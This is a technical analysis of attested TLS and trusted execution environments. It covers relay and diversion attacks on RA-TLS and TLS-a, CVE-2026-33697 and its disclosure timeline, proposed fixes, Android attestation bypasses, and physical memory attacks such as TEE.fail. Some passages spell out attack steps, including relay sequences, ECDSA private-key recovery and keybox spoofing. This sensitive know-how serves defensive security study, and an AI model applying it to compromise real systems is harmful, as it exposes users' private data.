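In a diversion attack, the client connects to a different machine from the one it asked for. An ordinary TLS certificate ties a public key to a name, such as a bank's web address. RA-TLS and the draft standard TLS-a replace that certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns what software the server is running but not whose server it is.

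1. Agent → attacker: a ClientHello meant for the model company's server.
2. Attacker → another data centre: the same ClientHello.
3. Other machine → agent, through the attacker: a ServerHello, genuine evidence for the approved software and valid signatures.
4. Agent → other machine: the encrypted request.

An attacker who diverts a request needs no keys and cannot read it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, therefore argues that diversion is dangerous only if the request reaches a machine that somebody can physically attack. This is reasonable for a model that discards each request, but less convincing for a storage service. For example, if two companies ran the same calendar server and each could read its own customers' records, diversion would let the wrong company read a user's hospital appointment.

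A worse version uses a stolen attestation key, the key that signs evidence, which can come from any machine whose certificate is still valid. The attacker diverts the connection to that machine, signs false evidence that the approved software is running, and reads the request. In a February 2025 message to an internet standards group, Sardar recommended requiring the ordinary certificate as well as the evidence. An attacker would then have to break into the particular machine that the client wanted.

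### Relay

In a relay attack, the agent's encrypted connection ends at the attacker, who fetches evidence from the genuine server. If the evidence contains only the client's nonce, *n*, the attack works like this:

1. Agent → attacker: a ClientHello containing *n*.
2. Attacker → genuine server: a new connection that also uses *n*.
3. Genuine server → attacker: evidence containing *n*.
4. Attacker → agent: the same evidence, in a handshake that uses the attacker's own keys.
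5. Agent → attacker: the request, which the attacker can decrypt.

The evidence is genuine and fresh, but it contains nothing about the agent's connection.

Many designs therefore add the server's public key to the evidence. The attacker then cannot complete step 4 without the matching private key, which signs the CertificateVerify message. Sardar's papers call this private key the ephemeral key, but this section calls it the TLS signing key because *x* and *y* are also ephemeral. An attacker who steals the TLS signing key can repeat the five steps and sign with it.

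*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) describes two ways someone else could get the server's key. A bug in the server's code might leak it, or somebody might supply the key to the server while it is running and keep a copy.

| Attack | Keys the attacker must hold | Who can read the request |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion to a genuine machine | None | The approved software, on the wrong machine |
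| Diversion to a compromised machine | That machine's attestation key | The attacker |
| Relay, with only a nonce in the evidence | None of the server's keys | The attacker |
| Relay, with the server's public key in the evidence | The server's TLS signing key | The attacker |

Attestation is supposed to add protection to ordinary TLS, so it is fair to fault an attested protocol that fails after a key theft. A thief with an ordinary website's private key can already impersonate that website. If the same theft also defeats an attested connection, the evidence has added little against this attacker.

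### The AsiaCCS analysis

Both main studies used ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol. It assumes that encryption and signatures work perfectly and searches for any sequence of messages that lets an attacker violate a stated security goal.

The earlier study, presented at AsiaCCS 2026, looked at diversion. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) summarises its main finding, that the protocols don't verify the server's identity. The study models a client that checks the evidence itself and a server in a virtual machine. The server's side has three private keys: a long-term key that identifies the physical machine, an attestation key and a TLS signing key. The attacker can obtain any of these keys in the model, and most of the security goals specify which key leaks would excuse a failure. The model assumes that the client knows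 the correct measurements and that nobody changes the software between measurement and use.

Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, gives the results for RA-TLS, in a version designed to work across vendors, and for TLS-a:

| Goal | RA-TLS (before the handshake) | TLS-a (during the handshake) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Met | Met |
| The evidence is fresh | Not met | Met |
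| The protocol does not expose the secret keys | Met | Met |
| The client reaches the server it asked for | Not met | Not met |
| The evidence belongs to this connection | Not met | Not met |

Sardar also tested five repairs to TLS-a. All five stopped diversion by making the client check the server's identity. Only one also tied the evidence to secrets from the connection, and the next study proposed a similar fix for relay attacks.

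### The ESORICS analysis

The later study, accepted for the ESORICS conference in September 2026, started from a version of TLS-a that was already safe from diversion, so any remaining attack would be a separate problem. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven options for the contents of the part of the evidence that the server's software can fill in. The table combines these options with the list of users in Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

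| No. | Value in the evidence | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, in its earlier specification |
| 2 | Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| 3 | Early exporter | None listed |
| 4 | Server's public key | None listed |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
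| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 6 of the TLS-a draft |

The early exporter is a value computed from the ClientHello. It does not depend on *g*<sup>*y*</sup>, so it cannot identify the secret that the two sides end up sharing.

The study measured each choice against three correlation goals, which all have the same form:

Client(*evidence*, *s*) and Server(*evidence*, *t*) → *s* = *t*

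In words, if a client accepts a piece of evidence on a connection with secret *s*, and a server produced that evidence on a connection with secret *t*, the two secrets must be the same. The goals differ in which secret they mean:

- *G1* concerns the Diffie–Hellman secret, *g*<sup>*xy*</sup>.
- *G2* concerns the client's handshake key, which depends on *g*<sup>*xy*</sup> and both Hello messages.
- *G3* concerns the client's application key, which encrypts the user's request.

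Any design that meets G3 also meets G2, and any that meets G2 also meets G1. In March 2026, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that all seven mechanisms analysed failed even G1. The seventh mechanism's failure is the most informative because that mechanism includes everything in mechanisms 2 to 6. None of the seven includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share.

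The proposed fix adds one. In simplified form, the server computes:

*binder* = KDF(handshake secret, both Hello messages, attestation nonce)

*evidence* = Sign(attestation key, *binder* ‖ H(server's public key) ‖ measurements)

The handshake secret is derived from the Diffie-Hellman value *g*<sup>*xy*</sup>. In a relay, the agent shares one secret with the attacker, and the attacker shares a different one with the genuine server. The binder in the server's evidence therefore doesn't match the one the agent computes, so the agent rejects the evidence. A stolen TLS signing key doesn't help the attacker, because the binder is signed with the attestation key.

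This fix meets G1 and G2 but not G3. The application key depends on all the messages up to the server's Finished, including the one that contains the evidence. To meet G3, the evidence would therefore have to include a value computed from itself. Two programs can't contain each other's hashes for the same reason. Sardar and colleagues think it may be impossible to meet G3 if attestation happens only during the handshake.

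How much this matters is less clear. In March, Sardar (2026) put the question to an IETF-affiliated group of cryptographers in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*. By July, Sardar and colleagues had stated in slides that G2 was not enough, because the handshake key protects only the client's Finished message and the server has not yet proved its identity when the two sides derive that key.

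### Attestation after the handshake

Waiting until the handshake is over removes the circularity. TLS has a function called an exporter, which derives a new value from a completed handshake. Both ends can compute the value, but nobody else can. In Sardar's March design, the client sends an attestation nonce over the open connection, and the server replies with:

*e* = Exporter("attestationRD", attestation nonce)

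*evidence* = Sign(attestation key, H(server's public key ‖ *e*) ‖ measurements)

The server also signs its reply with its long-term identity key, which guards against diversion. An attacker in the middle has two separate connections, each with a different value of *e*.

The client can request attestation again an hour later to check whether the server's software has changed. Sardar argues that any long connection needs such repeated checks, so attestation during the handshake only adds complexity. That argument is weaker for a phone that opens a connection, asks one question and closes it, because the extra round trip needed to attest after the handshake matters more.

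In April, Sardar listed no known attacks on attestation after the handshake. This is weaker evidence of security than a finished proof, and the formal analysis was still in progress in March.

### What happened next

The dates below come from Sardar and colleagues' September draft. The scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates security flaws from 0 to 10.

| Date | Event |
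|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to a vendor |
| 11 January 2026 | They inform the IETF |
| 27 February | Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on protected servers, acknowledges it publicly |
| 23 March | Cocos AI publishes a security advisory, scored 7.8 |
| 26 March | The flaw enters the public database as CVE-2026-33697, scored 7.5 |
| 22 July | The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archives its vulnerable sample code |
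| 23 July | The authors of the TLS-a draft withdraw it |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast, scored 7.4 |
| 16 August | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories, scored 9.1 each |
| 24 August | Edgeless Systems publishes another, scored between 9.0 and 10.0 |
| 3 September | Privasys publishes five advisories, scored 7.4 each |
| 4 September | Privasys moves two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake |

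According to *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The September draft lists Contrast and Meta's system as the remaining vulnerable implementations.

Meta's case matters most for phones because WhatsApp uses Private Processing to run AI features on Meta's servers. In March, Sardar reported that Private Processing's attestation evidence contained only the client's TLS nonce. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed the system thoroughly, though without formal methods, and had not found the relay attack. In July, slides by Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta under mechanism 1, but the September draft lists Meta's updated specification under mechanism 6.

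That change improves security if Meta's servers follow the new specification, because an attacker would now need a stolen TLS signing key, whereas before they needed none of the server's keys. The researchers still consider the system vulnerable. They say they have not taken real data from any real system, so they are not reporting an attack on WhatsApp users.

### How serious are the attacks?

The September draft counts 14 published entries, but there are fewer separate discoveries. Cocos AI's first advisory, CVE-2026-33697 and its counterpart in the European Union's database all describe the same flaw. Five of the Privasys advisories cover the same mistake in five programs. The entry with the highest score concerns Contrast failing to detect some substituted software images, and one of the entries scored 9.1 concerns code that accepts evidence with an empty field. Mistakes like these could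 occur regardless of when attestation happens. The draft also predicts 26 more entries, with preliminary scores.

The draft's comparison of CVE-2026-33697 to Heartbleed, a famous flaw in TLS software that also scored 7.5, is misleading. Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, while CVE-2026-33697 is useful only to an attacker who has obtained a private key.

Sources disagree about how hard it is to obtain the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a summary in a vulnerability database, describes physical access or advanced hardware attacks as necessary. Sardar and colleagues reject this, adding that poor random numbers and copied virtual machines could also expose a key. Sakurai accepts that software bugs might leak keys but treats them as outside the job of a trusted execution environment. That boundary won't matter to a user whose appointment leaks, but it helps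 show whose mistake needs fixing.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) accepts the research but objects to headlines that called the whole technology broken. The attacks leave the processor's isolation and the signatures on the evidence intact. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, sells an alternative in which a machine must pass attestation before it receives a secret that later connections rely on.

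This approach is sound if the secret stays safe, but Van Lare's claim that it makes diversion impossible is overstated. A genuine machine in the wrong data centre could pass attestation and receive the secret, unless somebody checks which machine it is. The connection that delivers the secret also needs its own protection against relays.

A successor to the TLS-a draft keeps attestation during the handshake, with a different binder, and adds attestation after the handshake for repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues object that the new binder still contains no shared secret. They accept that attestation after the handshake may stop relay attacks, but if it does, they see no reason to keep attestation during the handshake.

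### TLSLatch and TEE Anchor

TLSLatch, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, shows that early evidence can be useful if it covers the right value, in this case the *g*<sup>*y*</sup> that the server sends. It leaves TLS unchanged and adds a small program at each end. The server's program sees *g*<sup>*y*</sup> and obtains evidence containing a hash of that value. The client's program lets the ClientHello through, then holds back everything else until it has evidence that matches the *g*<sup>*y*</sup> it received.

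An attacker who has stolen the server's certificate key now fails whether they replace *g*<sup>*y*</sup> or forward it. They have no evidence that matches a replacement, and they cannot compute the encryption keys from the genuine *g*<sup>*y*</sup> without *y*, which the server generates anew for each connection.

Gu and colleagues compare designs by what an attacker must steal. In several older designs, a single long-lived key both identifies the server and links the evidence to it, so an attacker needs only that key. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which iPhones use for larger AI requests, separates these functions, so an attacker would need both the credential that identifies the service and a decryption key that Apple replaces periodically. In TLSLatch, the equivalent decryption key lasts for only one connection.

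TLSLatch handled 1 KB requests in 56.9 to 65.5% less time than a system that wraps the connection in a second encrypted tunnel. The tests used a protected server with Linux, Windows and macOS clients, but no phones. The design trusts the operating system inside the protected machine and requires clients to turn off TLS's shortcuts for reconnecting. TLSLatch doesn't help if the attacker controls a machine that the client's policy accepts and can read requests there.

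TEE Anchor lets a client check whose machine it has connected to. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for the permanent identifier of each of its processors. The client checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches one of these certificates, so a connection diverted to somebody else's machine fails. In Sakurai's tests, this check added about 5 milliseconds to verification on Intel processors.

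TEE Anchor mitigates relay attacks but does not prevent them all. If a software bug leaks a TLS signing key from a machine in the approved data centre, an attacker can relay evidence from that machine, and its identifier will match. It also suits servers better than phones, because phones are not kept in a guarded building and Android hides the chip's permanent identity from apps to prevent tracking.

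### A clean phone vouches for a rooted one

Phones also produce evidence about themselves, and that evidence can come from the wrong phone. In *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair*, Le Guevel (2026) describes work at the security company Quarkslab, where analysts usually study apps on rooted phones. Some banking and payment apps refuse to run on such phones. The apps' servers ask for a certificate, signed by the phone's secure hardware, showing whether the phone started with unmodified software.

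Le Guevel got past an attestation check on a rooted phone by supplying evidence from a second, unmodified phone. The secure hardware worked correctly on both phones, and no key leaked. The server's nonce didn't prevent the attack, because the unmodified phone signed it on request. The demonstration used Le Guevel's own test apps and server, so it doesn't show how many commercial apps are vulnerable.

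Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* recommends checking the certificate on a separate server, because a compromised phone could falsify a check made on the phone itself. This doesn't solve the relay problem, because the certificate describes a key and the phone that holds it but doesn't show that the app talking to the server is running on that phone.

A calendar in a protected virtual machine is safer because its certificate covers a key that only the measured calendar code holds. The company's server can encrypt the appointments so that only that key decrypts them. A second phone could still produce a valid certificate, but the appointments would reach the approved code on that phone rather than a program the attacker chose.

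### Channels that never leave the phone

A compromised host that carries messages between the agent and the calendar has the same opportunities as an attacker on the internet.

The simple relay attack, in which the evidence contains only a nonce, fails against AuthGraph because AuthGraph's signatures depend on the shared secret. The host can forward the calendar's chain to the agent but cannot sign for a connection of its own.

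A stolen key is more damaging. AuthGraph signs with the last private key in the calendar's DICE chain. If a bug leaks that key, the host can impersonate the calendar, even though the signature covers the shared secret. The fix for TLS-a survives a similar theft because it signs the binder with a separate attestation key that the server software can't reach. A DICE key also stays the same after a restart, so the host could keep using it until an update changes the calendar's software or something beneath it.

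Android's certificates for outside servers have a similar weakness. The RKP VM, which issues them, certifies the server's challenge and a new public key, much the same pair of values as mechanism 6. A developer could strengthen this by opening the TLS connection first, then having the calendar put a hash of the server's nonce and an exported value in the challenge. This fits within the 64-byte limit. The calendar must compute the exported value from its own connection, because a value supplied by the host could come from a different connection.

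An attacker can also divert a connection between components on the same phone. Suppose the attacker installs the genuine calendar on a second phone and signs in with a different account. The compromised host on the user's phone forwards the agent's messages to that calendar, which has a valid DICE chain, the right signer and an up-to-date version, so it satisfies a policy that checks only those things. The agent sends the hospital appointment, and the attacker reads it on the second phone.

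To prevent this, the agent has to check that both machines are on the same chip. Existing mechanisms such as the RKP VM's comparison of DICE chains and Intel's local attestation already do this. AuthGraph by itself doesn't require such a check, so anyone who uses its design to connect an agent to plug-ins must add one. A trusted service on the phone is a better place for the check, because comparing full chains would reveal the chip's permanent key to both companies.

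In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a same-machine check for computers with Intel's SGX. A trusted background program measures the app calling an enclave. The app carries messages between the program and the enclave, so a malicious app could forward the request to a clean computer and return that computer's evidence. To detect this, a second enclave beside the background program encrypts the verifier's nonce with its sealing key. The original enclave can derive the same key only if it is on the same computer and has the same signer. Sasaki and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif.

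That design would not protect the calendar from a compromised host, because it trusts the Linux kernel. It also requires both enclaves to have the same signer, but the agent and the calendar come from different companies.

The host could also divert the agent without a second phone by starting another copy of the calendar on the same chip. The copy would pass the same-chip check and correctly report that it had no appointments. Each protected machine has its own identifier in its DICE chain, so the agent can detect the switch if it recorded the original calendar's identifier when the user first connected it.

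## What a valid attestation proves and does not prove

Suppose the calendar company's server has checked that every signature in the certificate chain is valid, that the challenge matches, and that the connection ends at the machine the certificate describes, which rules out relays and diversions. The attestation then proves that a key certified by this manufacturer answered the server's challenge by signing a statement that the machine had loaded code with these hashes. On phones with remote provisioning, the certificate comes from the provisioning server, which relies on the manufacturer's record of the chip's key.

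A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the statement, but not that the statement is true or that the code handles appointments properly. To conclude that the user's appointments are safe, the company also needs every premise in this table.

| Premise | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The approved code is correct | Version 13 has a bug that sends appointments to the wrong account |
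| Nothing has changed since the measurement | A malicious invitation takes over the calendar after it starts |
| The measurements cover everything that affects the code's behaviour | The host supplies a settings file that names a different backup server |
| The expected hashes are the right ones | The company quietly approves a special build for one user |
| The phone is locked and in production mode | The owner has replaced the hypervisor |
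| The software and stored data are current | The host restores last week's data |
| The manufacturer and the provisioning server are honest | The server certifies a key that an attacker made |
| Nobody else has the signing keys | An attacker copies a key from another phone |
| The hardware keeps its secrets | An attacker taps the wires to the memory |

### Known code and correct code

A hash identifies a program without describing what it does. A calendar app that sends every appointment to an advertiser can still produce a valid attestation. Somebody has to read and test the code to find out how it behaves. Attestation then lets a server rely on that review by confirming that a particular phone is running the same code.

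A system can attest correctly and still have serious flaws, as Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) shows. The company audited WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones. Trail of Bits thinks Meta would have found many of the issues by testing how the system responded to malicious inputs and misbehaving components.

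### Time of check and time of use

A measurement describes the code at the moment of the check, but the appointments arrive later. Engineers call a flaw that exploits such a gap a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For the calendar, an attack might go like this:

1. At 9:00, the phone measures the calendar's code and starts it.
2. At 9:05, an attacker sends an invitation that exploits a bug and takes control of the calendar.
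3. At 9:10, the server sends a fresh challenge and gets a valid certificate with the expected hashes.
4. The server sends the appointments, and the attacker reads them.

The challenge proves that the signature is new, but the hashes still date from 9:00. Requesting another attestation every minute wouldn't help, because nothing recalculates the hashes. Restarting the calendar would remove an attacker who had changed only its memory, but the same invitation might let the attacker back in.

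Android blocks the simplest version of this attack, which is loading a new program into the calendar's memory and running it. According to the Android Open Source Project, a protected machine's security policy stops programs from running data as code. The attacker may still be able to misuse code that is already there, or change a value such as the address for backups.

The certificates that Android issues for ordinary apps' keys have a similar limit. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, they describe the phone's state when it generated the key. If an app generates a key in March and still uses it in September, the certificate shows the software the phone was running in March, whatever has happened to the phone since.

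Code can also change without any program writing to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that existing attestation protocols cannot detect this. Even research protocols that record the path a program takes through its code assume that the memory is correct. The paper's prototype, HammerWatch, uses a TPM to record memory errors and warnings from the memory chips, so that a verifier can see signs of an attack alongside the usual hashes. HammerWatch requires memory that can report these events.

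### Settings and inputs that nobody measured

Several of the flaws that Trail of Bits found came from data outside the measurement. After taking its measurements, WhatsApp's system loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that affect how programs run. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the `LD_PRELOAD` variable to load an extra library that copied every message, and the hashes would have stayed the same. Meta now restricts the characters in these settings and rejects dangerous variables.

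The system also did not measure its ACPI tables, in which the hypervisor describes the computer's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device and tricked the operating system into giving it access to protected memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

A third flaw was that WhatsApp's app read the patch level of AMD's firmware from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could put a false number. The app now takes the patch level from a certificate that AMD signs.

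The calendar could have the same kind of problem. Android's certificate lists the packages that the machine loaded, but not the files that the calendar reads afterwards. If one of those files contains the address of the backup server, a compromised host could change the address and receive the user's appointments. The developer could prevent this by putting the address in the measured package or signing the file. Invitations are harder to handle because nobody can know their contents in advance, so the calendar's code has to treat every one as potentially hostile.

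### Reference values and public logs

A verifier must know which hashes to expect. If the calendar company publishes only a hash, outsiders cannot tell what source code it came from. A reproducible build solves this, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An independent researcher can compile version 13 and compare its hash with the published one. In practice, small differences such as timestamps and file order often change the result. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress toward reproducible builds, but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

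The company could also publish a clean version for most people and approve a special build for one user. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how a journal app prevents this when it sends work to a protected server. The values the app accepts are part of its open-source code, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. But the company can't change the server's approved software until users have updated the app.

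A transparency log is more flexible. It is a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter or remove old ones without detection. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root remains. Suppose the log has eight entries and the calendar's hash is the third. If *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub> are the hashes of the first four entries and *R* is the combined hash of the last four, then:

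root = H(H(H(*h*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>) ‖ H(*h*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>4</sub>)) ‖ *R*)

A server that has *h*<sub>3</sub> needs only three other values to check that the calendar is in the log: *h*<sub>4</sub>, H(*h*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>) and *R*. In a log with a million entries, it would need about 20.

A dishonest operator might show one user a log that contains the special build and show everyone else a log without it. Independent witnesses can catch this by comparing the log roots that different people receive.

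*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how auditors can use public source code, published hashes and logs to find out what a server was running on a given day. A log leaves evidence of a bad release that somebody can find later, but it doesn't prevent the release. The calendar company's server could more safely accept any version with the right signature if it also required the version's hash to be in a public log. A thief with the signing key could not then use a malicious build in secret.

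### Unlocked phones and debugging

Android lets owners of many phones unlock the bootloader and install their own software. The Android Open Source Project says that unlocking erases the user's data and makes the private data of protected virtual machines unusable. Appointments already stored there therefore stay safe. But the owner can then replace pKVM itself, so no one should trust the phone's isolation to protect new appointments.

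A server can read the phone's boot state from the certificate for an app's key. The state is verified, self-signed, unverified or failed. "Self-signed" means that the phone started an operating system signed with a key other than the manufacturer's, usually the owner's. A company that accepts only verified phones will turn away some people who installed an alternative version of Android for better security. The server should also check the certificate's security level, because "software" means that no secure hardware protected the key.

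A verified boot state does not show what happened after the phone started. Maar's attacks gained root on phones with locked bootloaders, and a phone compromised this way would still report that it had started correctly.

Hardware debuggers are another risk because they can give direct access to a chip. Under Android's security model, a protected machine cannot use its existing keys while a hardware debugger is connected, so someone who attaches one shouldn't be able to decrypt the calendar's stored appointments.

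### Old data on a genuine machine

Up-to-date code can still use out-of-date data. *Hello Again*, a November 2026 paper, shows why this matters on laptops. Windows Hello lets people sign in with a short PIN, which is safe only if the computer limits the number of guesses. An attacker who can restore the computer's earlier state after each batch of guesses can keep trying until one works.

Laptops with AMD and Intel processors can use a flash chip with a counter to detect old data. A secret key authenticates the counter's messages. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a custom circuit board that intercepts traffic between the flash chip and the rest of the laptop, tested on the mainboard of a Framework Laptop 13. Flash chips made by Winbond leaked the secret key, so an attacker can forge the counter's messages. AMD's use of the counter had a separate flaw, so the attack works on AMD systems even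 if the flash chip is sound. A measurement of the laptop's code would not reveal this attack, because only the stored data changes.

Android's encrypted storage has a similar weakness, because the host can replace blocks with older versions. If the host corrupts a block instead, Microdroid reads garbage data and gets no error, so the calendar has to check for corruption too.

### The manufacturer and the provisioning server

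A dishonest provisioning server could certify a key made on an ordinary computer. Whoever held that key could then sign a statement that the genuine calendar was running in a protected machine, and the calendar company would see a normal certificate.

Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that trusted execution environments separate whoever runs a chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. In a data centre, these might be Microsoft, Intel and a customer. The separation is weaker on a Pixel phone that uses Gemini, because Google designs the phone's processor, develops Android and pKVM, runs the provisioning server and supplies the assistant. Attestation can still protect the user from an attacker who takes over Android, but it offers little protection against Google.

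Using evidence from several manufacturers doesn't necessarily reduce this dependence. The journal app checks certificates from both AMD and Nvidia, but each company vouches only for its own certificate chain. If either certified a false chip, that part of the evidence would be worthless.

### Physical attacks on servers

Since late 2024, researchers have found several cheap ways to defeat the protection of server memory. Server processors encrypt what they store in memory, but Sakurai explains that the encryption is deterministic:

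ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who records the traffic can work out which ciphertext stands for which value if there are only a few possible values. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this as building a dictionary.

A dictionary can be enough to steal a signing key. ECDSA, a common signature scheme that Intel uses for attestation, needs a new secret number *k* for each signature. If *z* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key, *n* is a public constant, and *r* and *s* make up the signature, then:

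*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

An attacker who works out *k* from the memory traffic can rearrange this to get the private key:

*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*

WireTap and TEE.fail record memory traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5.

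BadRAM and Battering RAM make two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one address to reach data that the processor protects at the other. BadRAM does this by reprogramming a memory module to report a false size. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses at start-up and records in the attestation that it has done so. Battering RAM evades that check by creating the duplicates after start-up.

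| Attack | Equipment | Cost | Result | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Reprogrammed memory module | About $10 | Bypassed the protection of AMD's virtual machines, including attestation | AMD added a check at start-up |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 interposer that redirects addresses | Under $50 | Extracted secrets from protected memory | Intel called it out of scope |
| WireTap | DDR4 interposer and logic analyser | About $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX | Intel called it out of scope |
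| TEE.fail | DDR5 interposer and home-made logic analyser | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX and TDX, and attacked AMD's encrypted memory | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |

The prices for Battering RAM and WireTap come from The Hacker News (2025). CyberInsider reports that TEE.fail's equipment included easily bought second-hand parts. WireTap took less than 45 minutes to extract a key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. TEE.fail's researchers used a stolen key to sign evidence containing nonsensical measurements, and the evidence passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

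AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because its design doesn't cover physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* defends this exclusion by arguing that customers already trust the data centre not to tamper with its machines. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, replies that the exclusion made sense when such attacks needed equipment worth millions of dollars.

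Keysight's argument is stronger where a verifier accepts evidence from any genuine chip. An attacker can then extract a key from their own server, without breaking into the data centre, and use it to sign false evidence. The verifier cannot tell that the key has been extracted. The attacker would still have to divert the user's connection, which a check on the machine's identity can prevent.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited a flaw in the unit that controls access to the chip's permanently stored secrets. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from this seed and the firmware's patch level, so anyone with the seed can pose as a fully updated machine.

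The same kind of theft would defeat a DICE chain. Anyone who extracted a phone's unique device secret could repeat the derivation with any code hash and produce valid certificates for a calendar that never ran.

### How far these results apply to phones

BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all targeted memory modules that plug into slots, which phones don't have. A phone's memory often sits in the same package as its processor, so an attacker would have to separate the chips and rebuild tiny connections without destroying the phone. The prices in the table are therefore a poor guide to the cost of attacking a phone.

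If an attacker managed to tap a phone's memory, the rest of the attack might be easier than on a server. If the phone's maker had left memory encryption off, the attacker could read the data directly. The RKP VM keeps its signing keys in that memory while it uses them.

Stronger memory encryption is possible. Sakurai notes that the older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack, because its ciphertext changed with every write. Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow.

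### Leaked Android keys and revocation

Leaked attestation keys are already a practical problem on Android. Before remote provisioning, manufacturers installed these keys in the factory and put the same key in many phones to limit tracking. People who modify phones have obtained some of these keys and shared them online in files called keyboxes. A phone with an unlocked bootloader can use a keybox to sign a certificate that describes the bootloader as locked.

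The calendar company's server should check every certificate against Google's published list of revoked keys, but Android's certificate format complicates revocation. *Key and ID attestation* gives every certificate for an app's key the serial number 1, and leaves the field for the location of a revocation list undecided. Because these certificates share a serial number, the list has to identify a certificate higher up the chain, which may belong to a factory key that many honest owners' phones share.

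Remote provisioning limits the damage from a leaked key to one phone. But revocation works only after somebody notices the leak, and a thief who uses the key sparingly may go unnoticed for a long time. An agent that checks plug-ins offline also can't download the latest revocation list, so it might accept a key that Google revoked the day before.

### When the attacker owns the phone

How serious a physical attack is depends on who relies on the evidence. An attacker has to get hold of the user's phone first if she is relying on the evidence to protect her calendar, but if a model's supplier is relying on it to protect the weights, the attacker may be the customer who bought the phone and already has physical access to it.

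Such a customer can take their time, and can buy more phones if the first attempts destroy some. One success is enough, because the attacker can copy the weights and share them. Revoking the phone's key afterwards won't get the weights back. The supplier also has to consider every type of phone its server accepts, since the attacker can choose the weakest.

A supplier can make stealing a model's weights harder by accepting only recent phones and limiting how many copies each account can download. If their theft would be disastrous, keeping the model off phones is safer.

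### Private messaging and the EFF's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, doubts that trusted execution environments (TEEs) make it safe to send private messages to an AI system on a server (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*). End-to-end encryption prevents the company that runs a messaging service from reading messages, but an AI feature has to read them to summarise them. Portnoy and Klosowski find AI that runs entirely on the phone "less concerning".

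dkg's article *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, published by the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, describes AI systems as a fundamental risk to the confidentiality of secure messaging. dkg considers the technology especially weak against a company as powerful as Meta, and recommends running the AI on the user's own device.

Meta's stated goal is for Private Processing not to make messages available to "Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else", according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Attestation alone cannot establish this, because the goal depends on the code, AMD, Nvidia and the physical security of the servers.

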